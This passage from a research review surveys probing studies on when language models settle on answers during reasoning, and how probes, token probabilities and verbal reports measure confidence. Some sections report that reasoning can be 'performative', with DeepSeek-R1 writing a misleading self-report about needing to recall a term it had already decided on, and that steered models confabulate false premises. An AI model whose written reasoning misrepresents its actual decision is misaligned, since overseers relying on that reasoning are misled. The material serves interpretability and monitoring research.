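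$$\hat{p}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le t} a_i\, W h_i\Bigr), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

Training sets the vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and $W$, which turns the weighted hidden states into scores for the four options.

This strength makes the result harder to interpret, because a probe that combines clues from hundreds of tokens might work out an answer that the model has not yet worked out. Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, got 28.2%, and concluded that the real probe reads out information instead of computing the answer. This control doesn't settle the point, because no probe, however powerful, could learn from random labels how to predict answers to new questions.

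On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates. Even there, the probe and forced answering were somewhat better than chance at the start for DeepSeek-R1. They were both wrong on the same question about 40% of the time, compared with 56% for two random guesses.

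To compare the probe with the monitor, Boppana and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the difference between the two curves' slopes. Zero means that the two methods improve at the same rate on average.

| Probe compared with monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Reasoning is performative, in the paper's terms, when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. The contrast between the two question sets is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for gpt-oss-120b. Because the measure compares slopes, it would miss the probe's lead over the monitor if that lead stayed constant. Some of the monitor's delay comes from its instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

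One MMLU-Redux question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe assigned over 90% probability to the answer DeepSeek-R1 eventually chose. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Its statement about needing to recall the term seems to have been a misleading self-report. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

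Probes could read the answer earlier in larger models. Average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. In the smallest model, probe accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answering became less accurate in the second half, perhaps because a forced answer depends too much on whatever the model is working out at that moment.

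### Backtracking and early stopping

Traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", which look like reports of uncertainty. To test whether they are, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. The monitor marked 2.0% of the steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

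The twofold difference shows that the phrases carry some information about whether the model was ever unsure. It doesn't support the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

Reconsiderations are weak evidence of when the model was unsure. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, they were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as elsewhere. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the window length and with how large a change counted as a jump.

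The probe's confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, so Boppana and colleagues used it to stop the reasoning early and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively, presumably at other thresholds. Scalena and colleagues had located their commitment boundary by cutting traces short. They then trained probes to recognize it and shortened traces by up to 55%.

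### Before the first word of reasoning

If an answer is readable at the start of a trace, the model may be writing the reasoning to fit it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not specially to reason. The models answered four types of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe used the hidden state at that colon to predict the answer.

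The probe is simple. It averages the hidden states $x$ at the colon over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$. AUROC (AUC in the table below) measures how well this score separates questions the model will answer "yes" from those it will answer "no".

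| Type of question | AUC across the five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does the conclusion fit the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

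Probes predicted the model's answers best where reasoning did not improve accuracy, and worst on the logic questions, where reasoning improved it most. On the anachronism questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999, so it must have been tracking the model's own answers, including its mistakes. The model was right 87.8% of the time, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of about 0.88 if the errors were split evenly between the two answers.

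Cox and colleagues then tested whether the direction $w$ influences the answer. At every token the model wrote, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at one layer:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". This steering often reversed correct answers, and it did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions orthogonal to $w$. This difference was clearest in the two largest models. The comparison matters more than the raw rate because strong random pushes also reversed about half the answers, as happens when a damaged model guesses on a yes-or-no question.

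The reasoning in the reversed answers went wrong in several ways. When steered toward "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, one model wrote that he was a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement.

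In a random sample of 200 traces that a language model had judged, it labelled 47 as confabulations, 40 as drawing an unsupported conclusion from true premises, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. It labelled the other five sound, which must be a mistake because every answer in the sample was wrong. When it judged all 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

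Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering continued through the tokens of the answer. It may therefore have pushed the model directly toward writing "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier decision. An experiment without steering suggests that the early answer is more of a default than a decision. On anachronism questions, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of correct answers, while replacing it with a subtly wrong argument changed 52% to 78%, even though the original answer had been almost perfectly predictable.

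Reasoning models may depend less on such defaults. In gpt-oss-20b, the AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronism questions, and steering along $w$ had almost no effect on any of the four types.

### Arithmetic that needs its written steps

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model has to find B = 5 before it can find A = 6. Three worked examples in the prompt showed it how to write out each step.

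They trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 more with different sums. A variable counted as computed at the first position where a probe at any layer passed 90% accuracy:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t : \max_\ell \mathrm{acc}(t, \ell, v) > 0.9\,\}$$

Position 0 is the start of the reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, B passed the threshold at position 16 and A at position 36, each within a few tokens of where the model wrote the value. Before the reasoning began, the best probe predicted A correctly 17.9% of the time. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probe's accuracy at that point ranged from 17.8% to 26.0% for A and from 28.9% to 67.4% for B, which needs a single addition. The models had apparently done part of the easiest step while reading the question, but almost none of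 the second step.

They also tested cause and effect by replacing some of the hidden states with those from a different problem. Replacing states in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect. The low probe accuracy before the reasoning is better evidence that the answer did not yet exist than the small effect of replacing question states, because the replacement test kept the original reasoning text in place. With "A = 1 + 5" already written, the model could reach the answer without going back to the question.

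Kudo and colleagues point out that the two sets of findings are compatible. Most of Cox and colleagues' questions need only facts or common sense, and their probes did worst on logic, which resembles the arithmetic. The results for DeepSeek-R1 fit too. An answer tends to be readable early when the model could have given it without reasoning, which is common for recall questions and judgments of plausibility but rare for multi-step arithmetic and logic. This also depends on the model, since a question that a small model needs several written steps to answer may need none in a larger one.

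### The candidate about to be written

A probe that seems to read the final answer from the middle of a trace may only be detecting the next word. Suppose a model is working through a puzzle and is about to write "It can't be Anna". Just before the name, the hidden state must contain whatever the model needs to write "Anna". If the final answer is also Anna, the probe could predict it correctly from that information alone.

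Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. They chose positions just before a wrong candidate first appeared in the reasoning, using only traces where the right one had not yet appeared. At those positions they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer.

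| | Next candidate mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe accuracy | 0.966 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, chance | 0.234 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy | 0.867 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chance | 0.244 | 0.192 |

Chance is higher for the next candidate because the choice of positions rules out the right one. After subtracting chance from each score, the gap for Qwen3.5-4B is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70.

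The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Probe accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, probe accuracy also rose a few tokens before each value appeared.

A low score could also mean that the probe was too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. The probe's accuracy was 0.221 without the added signal, 0.249 with the signal at a thirtieth of full strength, and 0.317 at a tenth. Any signal of the model's own was therefore very faint in the form they planted, though it could still have been present in another form.

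An exploratory test replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. What a probe predicts best at such positions may therefore be largely unrelated to the final answer.

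Han and colleagues also found a case where the result reversed. They ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU questions, used an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues', and looked only at positions where the next option mentioned differed from the final choice. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points when predicting the next option and by 63 when predicting the final choice. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the final choice stays the same throughout a trace while the next option keeps changing.

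Other checks suggest that the probe was tracking the model's choice. Before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe was already 40 points better than guessing. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's choice 79.8% of the time and the correct option only 11.5%. Han and colleagues had fixed the design before generating the data, although two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks.

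The two results differed in model, task, probe and choice of positions. Qwen3.5-4B also showed the reversed pattern on MMLU, in a less strictly controlled run, so the model alone does not explain the reversal. The task probably matters, since MMLU questions often need only recall. The probe may matter too. On MMLU, Han and colleagues' single-position probe could not decode Qwen3.5-4B's answer at the end of the question, just as Boppana and colleagues' linear probe mostly failed where their attention probe succeeded. Varying the model and the task separately would have helped, but the probes for the next candidate model did not train reliably on the puzzles.

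### An answer can be readable without being preferred

A probe that finds the final answer does not show that the model would give that answer if asked. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compared the answer a model would give at each step with what probes could find. It tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B, from successive stages of training, on additions of four- and six-digit numbers.

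The study cut 231 traces after each natural step and asked all three versions for an immediate answer. In traces that ended correctly, the models could often give the right answer before any reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Half-finished calculations seem to bias the model toward partial results.

Stable correct answers came late in the trace. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of answers were right and stayed right at every later check, across all pairings of the version that wrote the trace and the version that answered. At 80% of the way through, the maximum was 44.4%. The paper concludes that an answer can be decodable from the hidden states even when the model currently prefers a different one, and that the preferred answer may later change.

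A model may also be able to answer correctly without reasoning even when probes can't find the answer in its hidden states beforehand. At the end of the question, linear probes predicted the digits of the sum with about 23% accuracy, no better than the 25% from always guessing the most common digit. Yet on 100 shorter problems, the earliest and latest versions of the model got 99% and 98% right without any reasoning. The probes may have been too weak, since each was trained on fewer than 200 problems. Or the model may work out each digit only as it writes it, so the answer is not yet in the hidden states at the end of the question.

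### Checks that a probe result needs

A high probe score shows that the hidden states contain information about the answer. Several more checks are needed to show that the model has decided on an answer, and none of these studies includes all of them.

The test set should include enough questions that the model gets wrong, because when the model is right, a probe that detects the correct option gives the same results as one that detects the model's choice. Within a reasoning trace, the experimenter should train a second probe to predict which option the trace mentions next, and compare each probe with a baseline suited to its target. The second probe matters less before the reasoning starts, when the model is usually not about to name an option. If the first probe detects no answer, the experimenter can plant a signal to test whether the probe could have detected one, and check the training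 record to see whether the probe learned anything.

Forcing the model to answer at the same point and at later points gives more information about which answer it prefers and whether that preference is stable. Forced answers are biased toward recent text, so disagreement with the probe is hard to interpret, but agreement is more informative. For DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, the probe and the forced answer both usually matched the final choice from the start of the trace, which is the best evidence here for an early decision.

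That case lacks an intervention. A convincing experiment would change the hidden state early, leave the later states alone, let the model write new reasoning, and test whether the final answer changes accordingly. It would also need equally large random changes for comparison, and proof that the method can change an answer at all. Cox and colleagues included the random comparison but kept steering while the model wrote its answer. Han and colleagues steered at the point where the model gives its answer, but none of 400 answers changed, so they drew no causal conclusion from that test.

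## Confidence before the answer and at its first tokens

The probes described so far mostly predict which answer a model will give. Other probes predict whether the answer will be right, and can do so as early as the end of the question. At that point they can predict fairly well whether a model will recall a fact, but much less well whether a long calculation will succeed. Once the model starts its answer, the probabilities of its first tokens provide another measure of confidence, which takes almost no computation.

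### Predicting success from the question alone

To train their P(IK) classifier, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". In one version, they attached an extra output to the model that can give a score at any token. In another, they trained the model to state a percentage in words. Including a few examples in the prompt did not give the second version the large gains they had hoped for on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

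*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler probe that, like Cox and colleagues' yes-or-no probe, subtracts one average hidden state from another. Both averages come from the last token of the question, one over questions the model went on to get right and the other over those it got wrong. The difference between them gives a direction, and a question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The paper computes the direction from trivia questions in six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tests it on other subjects. It compares the probe with the model's verbal confidence and with a classifier given only the text of the question. The table shows the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models.

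| Test questions | Hidden state | Question text | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the question text alone predicted success slightly better than the hidden state, so a good score there could just mean the probe detects hard questions. The results on other subjects are better evidence that the hidden state contains information specific to the model. There are exceptions, such as simple sums, where the largest model's verbal confidence reached 0.91, against 0.84 for its hidden state. The paper nevertheless claims a lead of at least 28 points over the best baseline on that task.

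All three methods were close to chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent success at recall and success at arithmetic reasoning separately. Their probes did reasonably well on each set of questions when trained on that set. The hidden state therefore probably contains a signal for GSM8K, but a direction learned from trivia doesn't capture it.

Some models replied "I don't know" unprompted, and the questions that drew this reply had even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong. This suggests that the direction partly tracks confidence, although such replies counted as wrong answers in the training data. High-scoring errors were often near misses. For example, Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

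### Predicting whether reasoning will succeed

When a model reasons before answering, a probe at the end of the question has to predict the result of hundreds of tokens that the model has not yet generated. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two small models on three sets of mathematics problems. The data were balanced so that half the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. The baseline, an older language model called BERT, received only the text.

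| Model and problems | BERT, before reasoning | Probe, before reasoning | Probe, after all the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral-7B, school | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

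Before the reasoning began, the probe always beat BERT, but sometimes by less than 3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. The experiment also stopped every response at 512 tokens. Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. A probe could then do well just by predicting which solutions would be long.

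The reasoning added little to the probe's accuracy for Llama on the olympiad and school problems. It added most for Mistral on algebra, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2% in the last tenth of the response. BERT improved there too, reaching 71.8%. Afzal and colleagues found that Mistral's failed answers often included a remark that the multiple-choice options must be mistaken, so at least part of the late signal was visible in the text.

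More reasoning seems to make success harder to predict from the question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained linear probes on the tokens between the question and the response, and ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, which they take as a sign that the information was still there but less accessible.

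These AUROC figures are less reliable than they look. Each is an average over three problem sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked the two it got wrong.

A larger test on 2,975 competition problems gives firmer evidence. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The nonlinear probe's correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.11, and that of a baseline using only the words in the question fell from 0.42 to 0.25. Success was therefore harder to predict from the question at high effort with all three methods, as one would expect if success depended more on what happened during the reasoning. The measure may also have become noisier, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each success rate from only five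 attempts.

The probes could still predict how hard students had found each problem, with a correlation of 0.83 or more at every effort level. The model also wrote longer traces for problems that students found hard, including ones it solved reliably. A confidence estimate based on how hard students find a problem would be too low for a model that has become better than the students.

Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of several models and sent each problem to the model with the highest value of

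$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a cheap model with a 90% chance and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.88, beating an expensive one with a 95% chance and a cost of 1, which scores 0.75. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the strongest option at about 70% lower cost.

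### Stated confidence before and after the same answer

Kale compared verbal confidence before and after answering in seven models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The nine question sets fall into three groups:

- factual recall: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA
- logic and common sense: RiddleBench, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA
- mathematics: GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH

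The first prompt told the model not to solve the problem. It asked the model to think briefly about the complexity, the number of steps and what might go wrong, and to output only a percentage. After the model answered the question, a final prompt reminded it that it had done so and asked for the probability that its answer was correct.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
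| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models, facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Five open models, logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
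| Five open models, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Confidence after the answer was usually better, but often only slightly. The biggest improvement was in mathematics for the two closed models, whose average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 while their ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Nearly all the rise in AUROC came from Claude, whose pre-answer confidence was no better than chance at separating the problems it would solve from those it would not. This could happen if Claude gave nearly every problem the same percentage. GPT-5.4's AUROC rose by only 0.03, less than the spread across repeated runs.

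Kale attributes the gain in mathematics to the length of the solutions. A long solution produces information that the question alone does not provide, whereas a model does most of the processing needed to recall a fact by the end of the question. This fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that small models compute most intermediate values only as they write them. But the open models gained less in mathematics (0.03) than on facts (0.05). They may be too weak to detect errors in their own working, in which case a long solution gives them little usable information.

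Logic was the only area where the closed models' confidence discriminated better before answering (average AUROC 0.73) than after (about 0.70). Claude accounts for the whole decline, which may be due to chance.

The calibration figures do not apply to ordinary use, because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. Strong models get nearly all school mathematics problems right, so the selection must contain far more errors than a user would normally see. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% is perfectly calibrated, yet on such a selection its ECE would be at least 0.30. AUROC does not depend on the share of right answers, so it is the safer measure here. The two confidence prompts also differed in wording as well as position, so wording may explain some of the difference between their results.

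### Training a probe to predict a later probe

For the open models, Kale also trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each confidence prompt. Before the answer, the probes beat verbal confidence by 0.11 AUROC on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. After the answer, the gains were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. The probes also had much lower ECE on facts and logic, but that comparison favours them because they were trained on marked answers from the same selection. They could therefore learn the selection's overall accuracy, which the models had no access to.

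In these models, the method of measuring confidence mattered at least as much as the timing. The pre-answer probes had an average AUROC of 0.70 on facts, 0.63 on logic and 0.63 on mathematics. Verbal confidence after the answer reached 0.66, 0.59 and 0.62.

Post-answer probes did better still, but using one means waiting for the answer, which raised the cost by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.5. Kale therefore trained a pre-answer predictor to imitate the post-answer probe. (Reinforcement learning can instead train the model itself to state better confidence before it answers.) The method has two steps:

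1. Train a teacher probe on post-answer hidden states, with right and wrong answers as labels. For each training question $i$, it outputs a probability $t_i$ that the answer is correct.
2. Train a student $D$ on the pre-answer hidden states to reproduce those probabilities, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \bigl(D(h_{\text{pre},i}) - t_i\bigr)^2$$

After training, only the student is needed, and it needs only the question.

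| AUROC | Ordinary pre-answer probe | Student | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the student closed 58% of the gap on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. The paper's figures are 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because it averaged the ratios differently.

The student cannot see the future answer, but it outperforms an ordinary probe with the same input, probably because its training targets are less noisy. If the post-answer state kept everything that was in the pre-answer state, an ideal teacher's probabilities for a given pre-answer state would average to the true probability of success there, just as an ideal reporter's do. The ordinary probe is trained to estimate that same average from the labels. These are noisier than the teacher's probabilities, which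 the student learns from, because each label must be 0 or 1 even when the teacher would give 0.7. If this explanation is right, the method makes better use of the information available before the answer but adds none.

Kale reports that students trained on 25 examples had lower calibration error than ordinary probes trained on the same number. The full method needs more data than this, because the teacher had trained on the full set of marked answers. With enough training examples, students also transferred to new question sets within the same group. They did not transfer reliably between facts, logic and mathematics, which matches the failure of the trivia direction on GSM8K.

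### The first token of the answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turned the probabilities of an answer's possible first tokens into a confidence score. They skipped spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", took the 100 most probable tokens at the next position, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. With $K = 100$,

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i$$

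The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the probabilities are. The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives probability 0.9 to the token that begins "Canberra" and 0.05 each to those that begin "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Then $H$ is 0.39, log 100 is 4.61, and the score is 0.91. If four cities had 0.25 each, the score would still be 0.70. The score ranks answers by confidence, but it is not a probability of being right.

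They tested it on 2,000 factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main baseline was agreement between samples. For each question, the model sampled ten more answers, a second model grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and the score was the share of samples that matched the original answer.

| Confidence signal | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.820 |
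| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Verbal confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

The first-token score's lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. Part of the lead may come from the small number of samples. The share of ten samples that agree can take only eleven values, which produces many ties between right and wrong answers, while the first-token score varies continuously. Still, adding agreement in meaning to the first-token score raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, and it required generating ten extra answers.

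The score should fail in several situations. A model can be confident and wrong, which Gabriel and Wang acknowledge. It can also be sure of a fact but unsure how to phrase it. If it splits its probability evenly between "United" and "America" for the same country, the score is 0.85, lower than for the model with real doubts about Australia's capital. The score can also be too high when rival answers share a first token, because a model that is undecided between John Adams and John Quincy Adams may be certain of "John". On TriviaQA, the score's lead over agreement in meaning was 0.016, compared with 0.036 on PopQA, whose answers are shorter and less varied.

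All of these tests used direct answers. The score may be much less useful for reasoning models, because a model whose reasoning trace already contains "60 + 35 = 95" would probably give "95" a very high probability whether or not the working was right.

In classification tasks, a confident first token can also reflect how common a label is. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, warn that models tend to predict frequent labels with very low entropy even when they have not understood the text. Their correction multiplies the entropy by $(1 - P_{\text{prior}})^2$, where $P_{\text{prior}}$ is how common the predicted label is. At equal entropy, this makes a frequent label look more reliable than a rare one. That is reasonable if predictions of frequent labels are right more often, but it worsens the overconfidence they describe if those predictions are overconfident.

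*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with verbal confidence in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The two often diverged, so a model might state high confidence in an option whose token had a low probability. Combining both signals with a measure of their agreement gave better calibration than either signal alone.

### Finding the answer inside a longer response

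A first-token score is of little use when the answer is a full sentence. If a model writes "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia", its first token is "The", which would be just as likely before a wrong city. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) dealt with this by locating the exact answer, here "Columbia", inside the response. A combination of simple rules and a second language model extracted the answer, and a text search then found its tokens. The study trained probes at four positions around it:

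- the token just before the answer
- the answer's first token
- the answer's last token
- the token just after it, where some models store an evaluation of what they have written

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which built on the earlier work, found that probes on the exact answer tokens detected factual errors better than probes at any other position. A probe at the end of a long response may miss a signal that was clear a few dozen tokens earlier. Probing the answer tokens requires locating them first, and the response may not contain an answer.

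Some responses don't contain a single answer. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied arguments about student essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, the Advocate, described an essay's strengths, and another, the Skeptic, criticized it. GPT-5-mini then graded both arguments. The researchers computed statistics of the token probabilities, such as the median, range and slope, over the first few tokens, the final half and the whole response, and checked which were associated with better grades.

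Their abstract describes confidence in the first few tokens as "consistently the strongest predictor", but their results are more mixed. For the Advocate on one of the two essay sets, the median over the whole response was the best predictor of every grade. In the other cases, the best predictor was the range of log-probabilities over the first three tokens. The best correlations were between 0.09 and 0.39, and even these are probably too high, because they are the highest from a long list of statistics.

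The early tokens did better at flagging serious failures by the Advocate, such as invented evidence, with an AUROC of 0.85 on one essay set and 0.76 on the other. For the Skeptic, the AUROC was about 0.63. The Skeptic's failures were mostly procedural, such as commenting on placeholders like "@CAPS1" that it had been instructed to ignore. Keramati and colleagues suggest that these errors don't affect the token probabilities in the same way.

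### A spike where the answer first appears

In a reasoning trace, the final answer often appears long before the model presents it as the answer. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, measured confidence around that first appearance with

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in \text{top } K} \log P(k \mid \text{text before token } i), \qquad K = 20$$

A higher value means more confidence because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the others in the top 20 become extremely unlikely, and their large negative logarithms raise the value. With only two tokens, an even split gives 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

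Nagle and colleagues used a language model to find where the final answer first appeared in each of 3,200 traces on mathematics, science and coding problems. When they lined up the traces at that point and averaged them, confidence spiked sharply there, but the spike was hard to see in a single trace. "Hmm" and "okay" were more common before the answer appeared and "another" was more common after it, which would fit a model that has moved on to checking or trying other methods.

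The spike could occur even if the model has not recognized its final answer. In "60 + 35 = 95", the text before the equals sign almost determines the next number, so confidence would probably also rise at the intermediate result in "10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes". Averaging the traces around intermediate results would show whether the spike is specific to final answers. The answer's first appearance can also come before the commitment point, since a model may write a number, doubt it, and return to it later.

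A single trace is too noisy for the spike to be useful on its own, so Nagle and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's last-layer hidden states to detect when the answer had appeared. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier's estimates differed from the marked positions by a median of 7 tokens.

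## The evaluation formed just after the answer

Token probabilities show how strongly a model favoured an answer while writing it. Once the answer is complete, the model can also process it as a whole. Experiments on open-weight models suggest that a judgment of the answer forms at the token right after it, before the model is prompted for one, and that the model's stated confidence draws on this judgment. The judgment contains information that the token probabilities lack, but it has not proved more accurate.

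### First-order and second-order confidence

Research on human decisions distinguishes first-order confidence, which comes from the same internal signal that produced the choice, from second-order confidence, which comes from a separate evaluation of the choice. Fleming and Daw (2017) compared the two mathematically in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, using a task in which an observer judges whether something is moving left or right.

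The observer gets a noisy internal reading, $X_{\text{act}}$, which varies around −1 for leftward motion and around 1 for rightward motion. It answers "right" if the reading is above zero. If both directions are equally common and the noise is normal with variance 1, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid X_{\text{act}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X_{\text{act}}}}$$

A reading of 0.5 produces the answer "right" with a confidence of 0.73, and a reading of −0.5 produces "left" with the same confidence. A first-order observer can be unsure, but it can't conclude that it chose wrongly. Its confidence never falls below 0.5, because any reading that made the other direction more likely would also have changed the answer.

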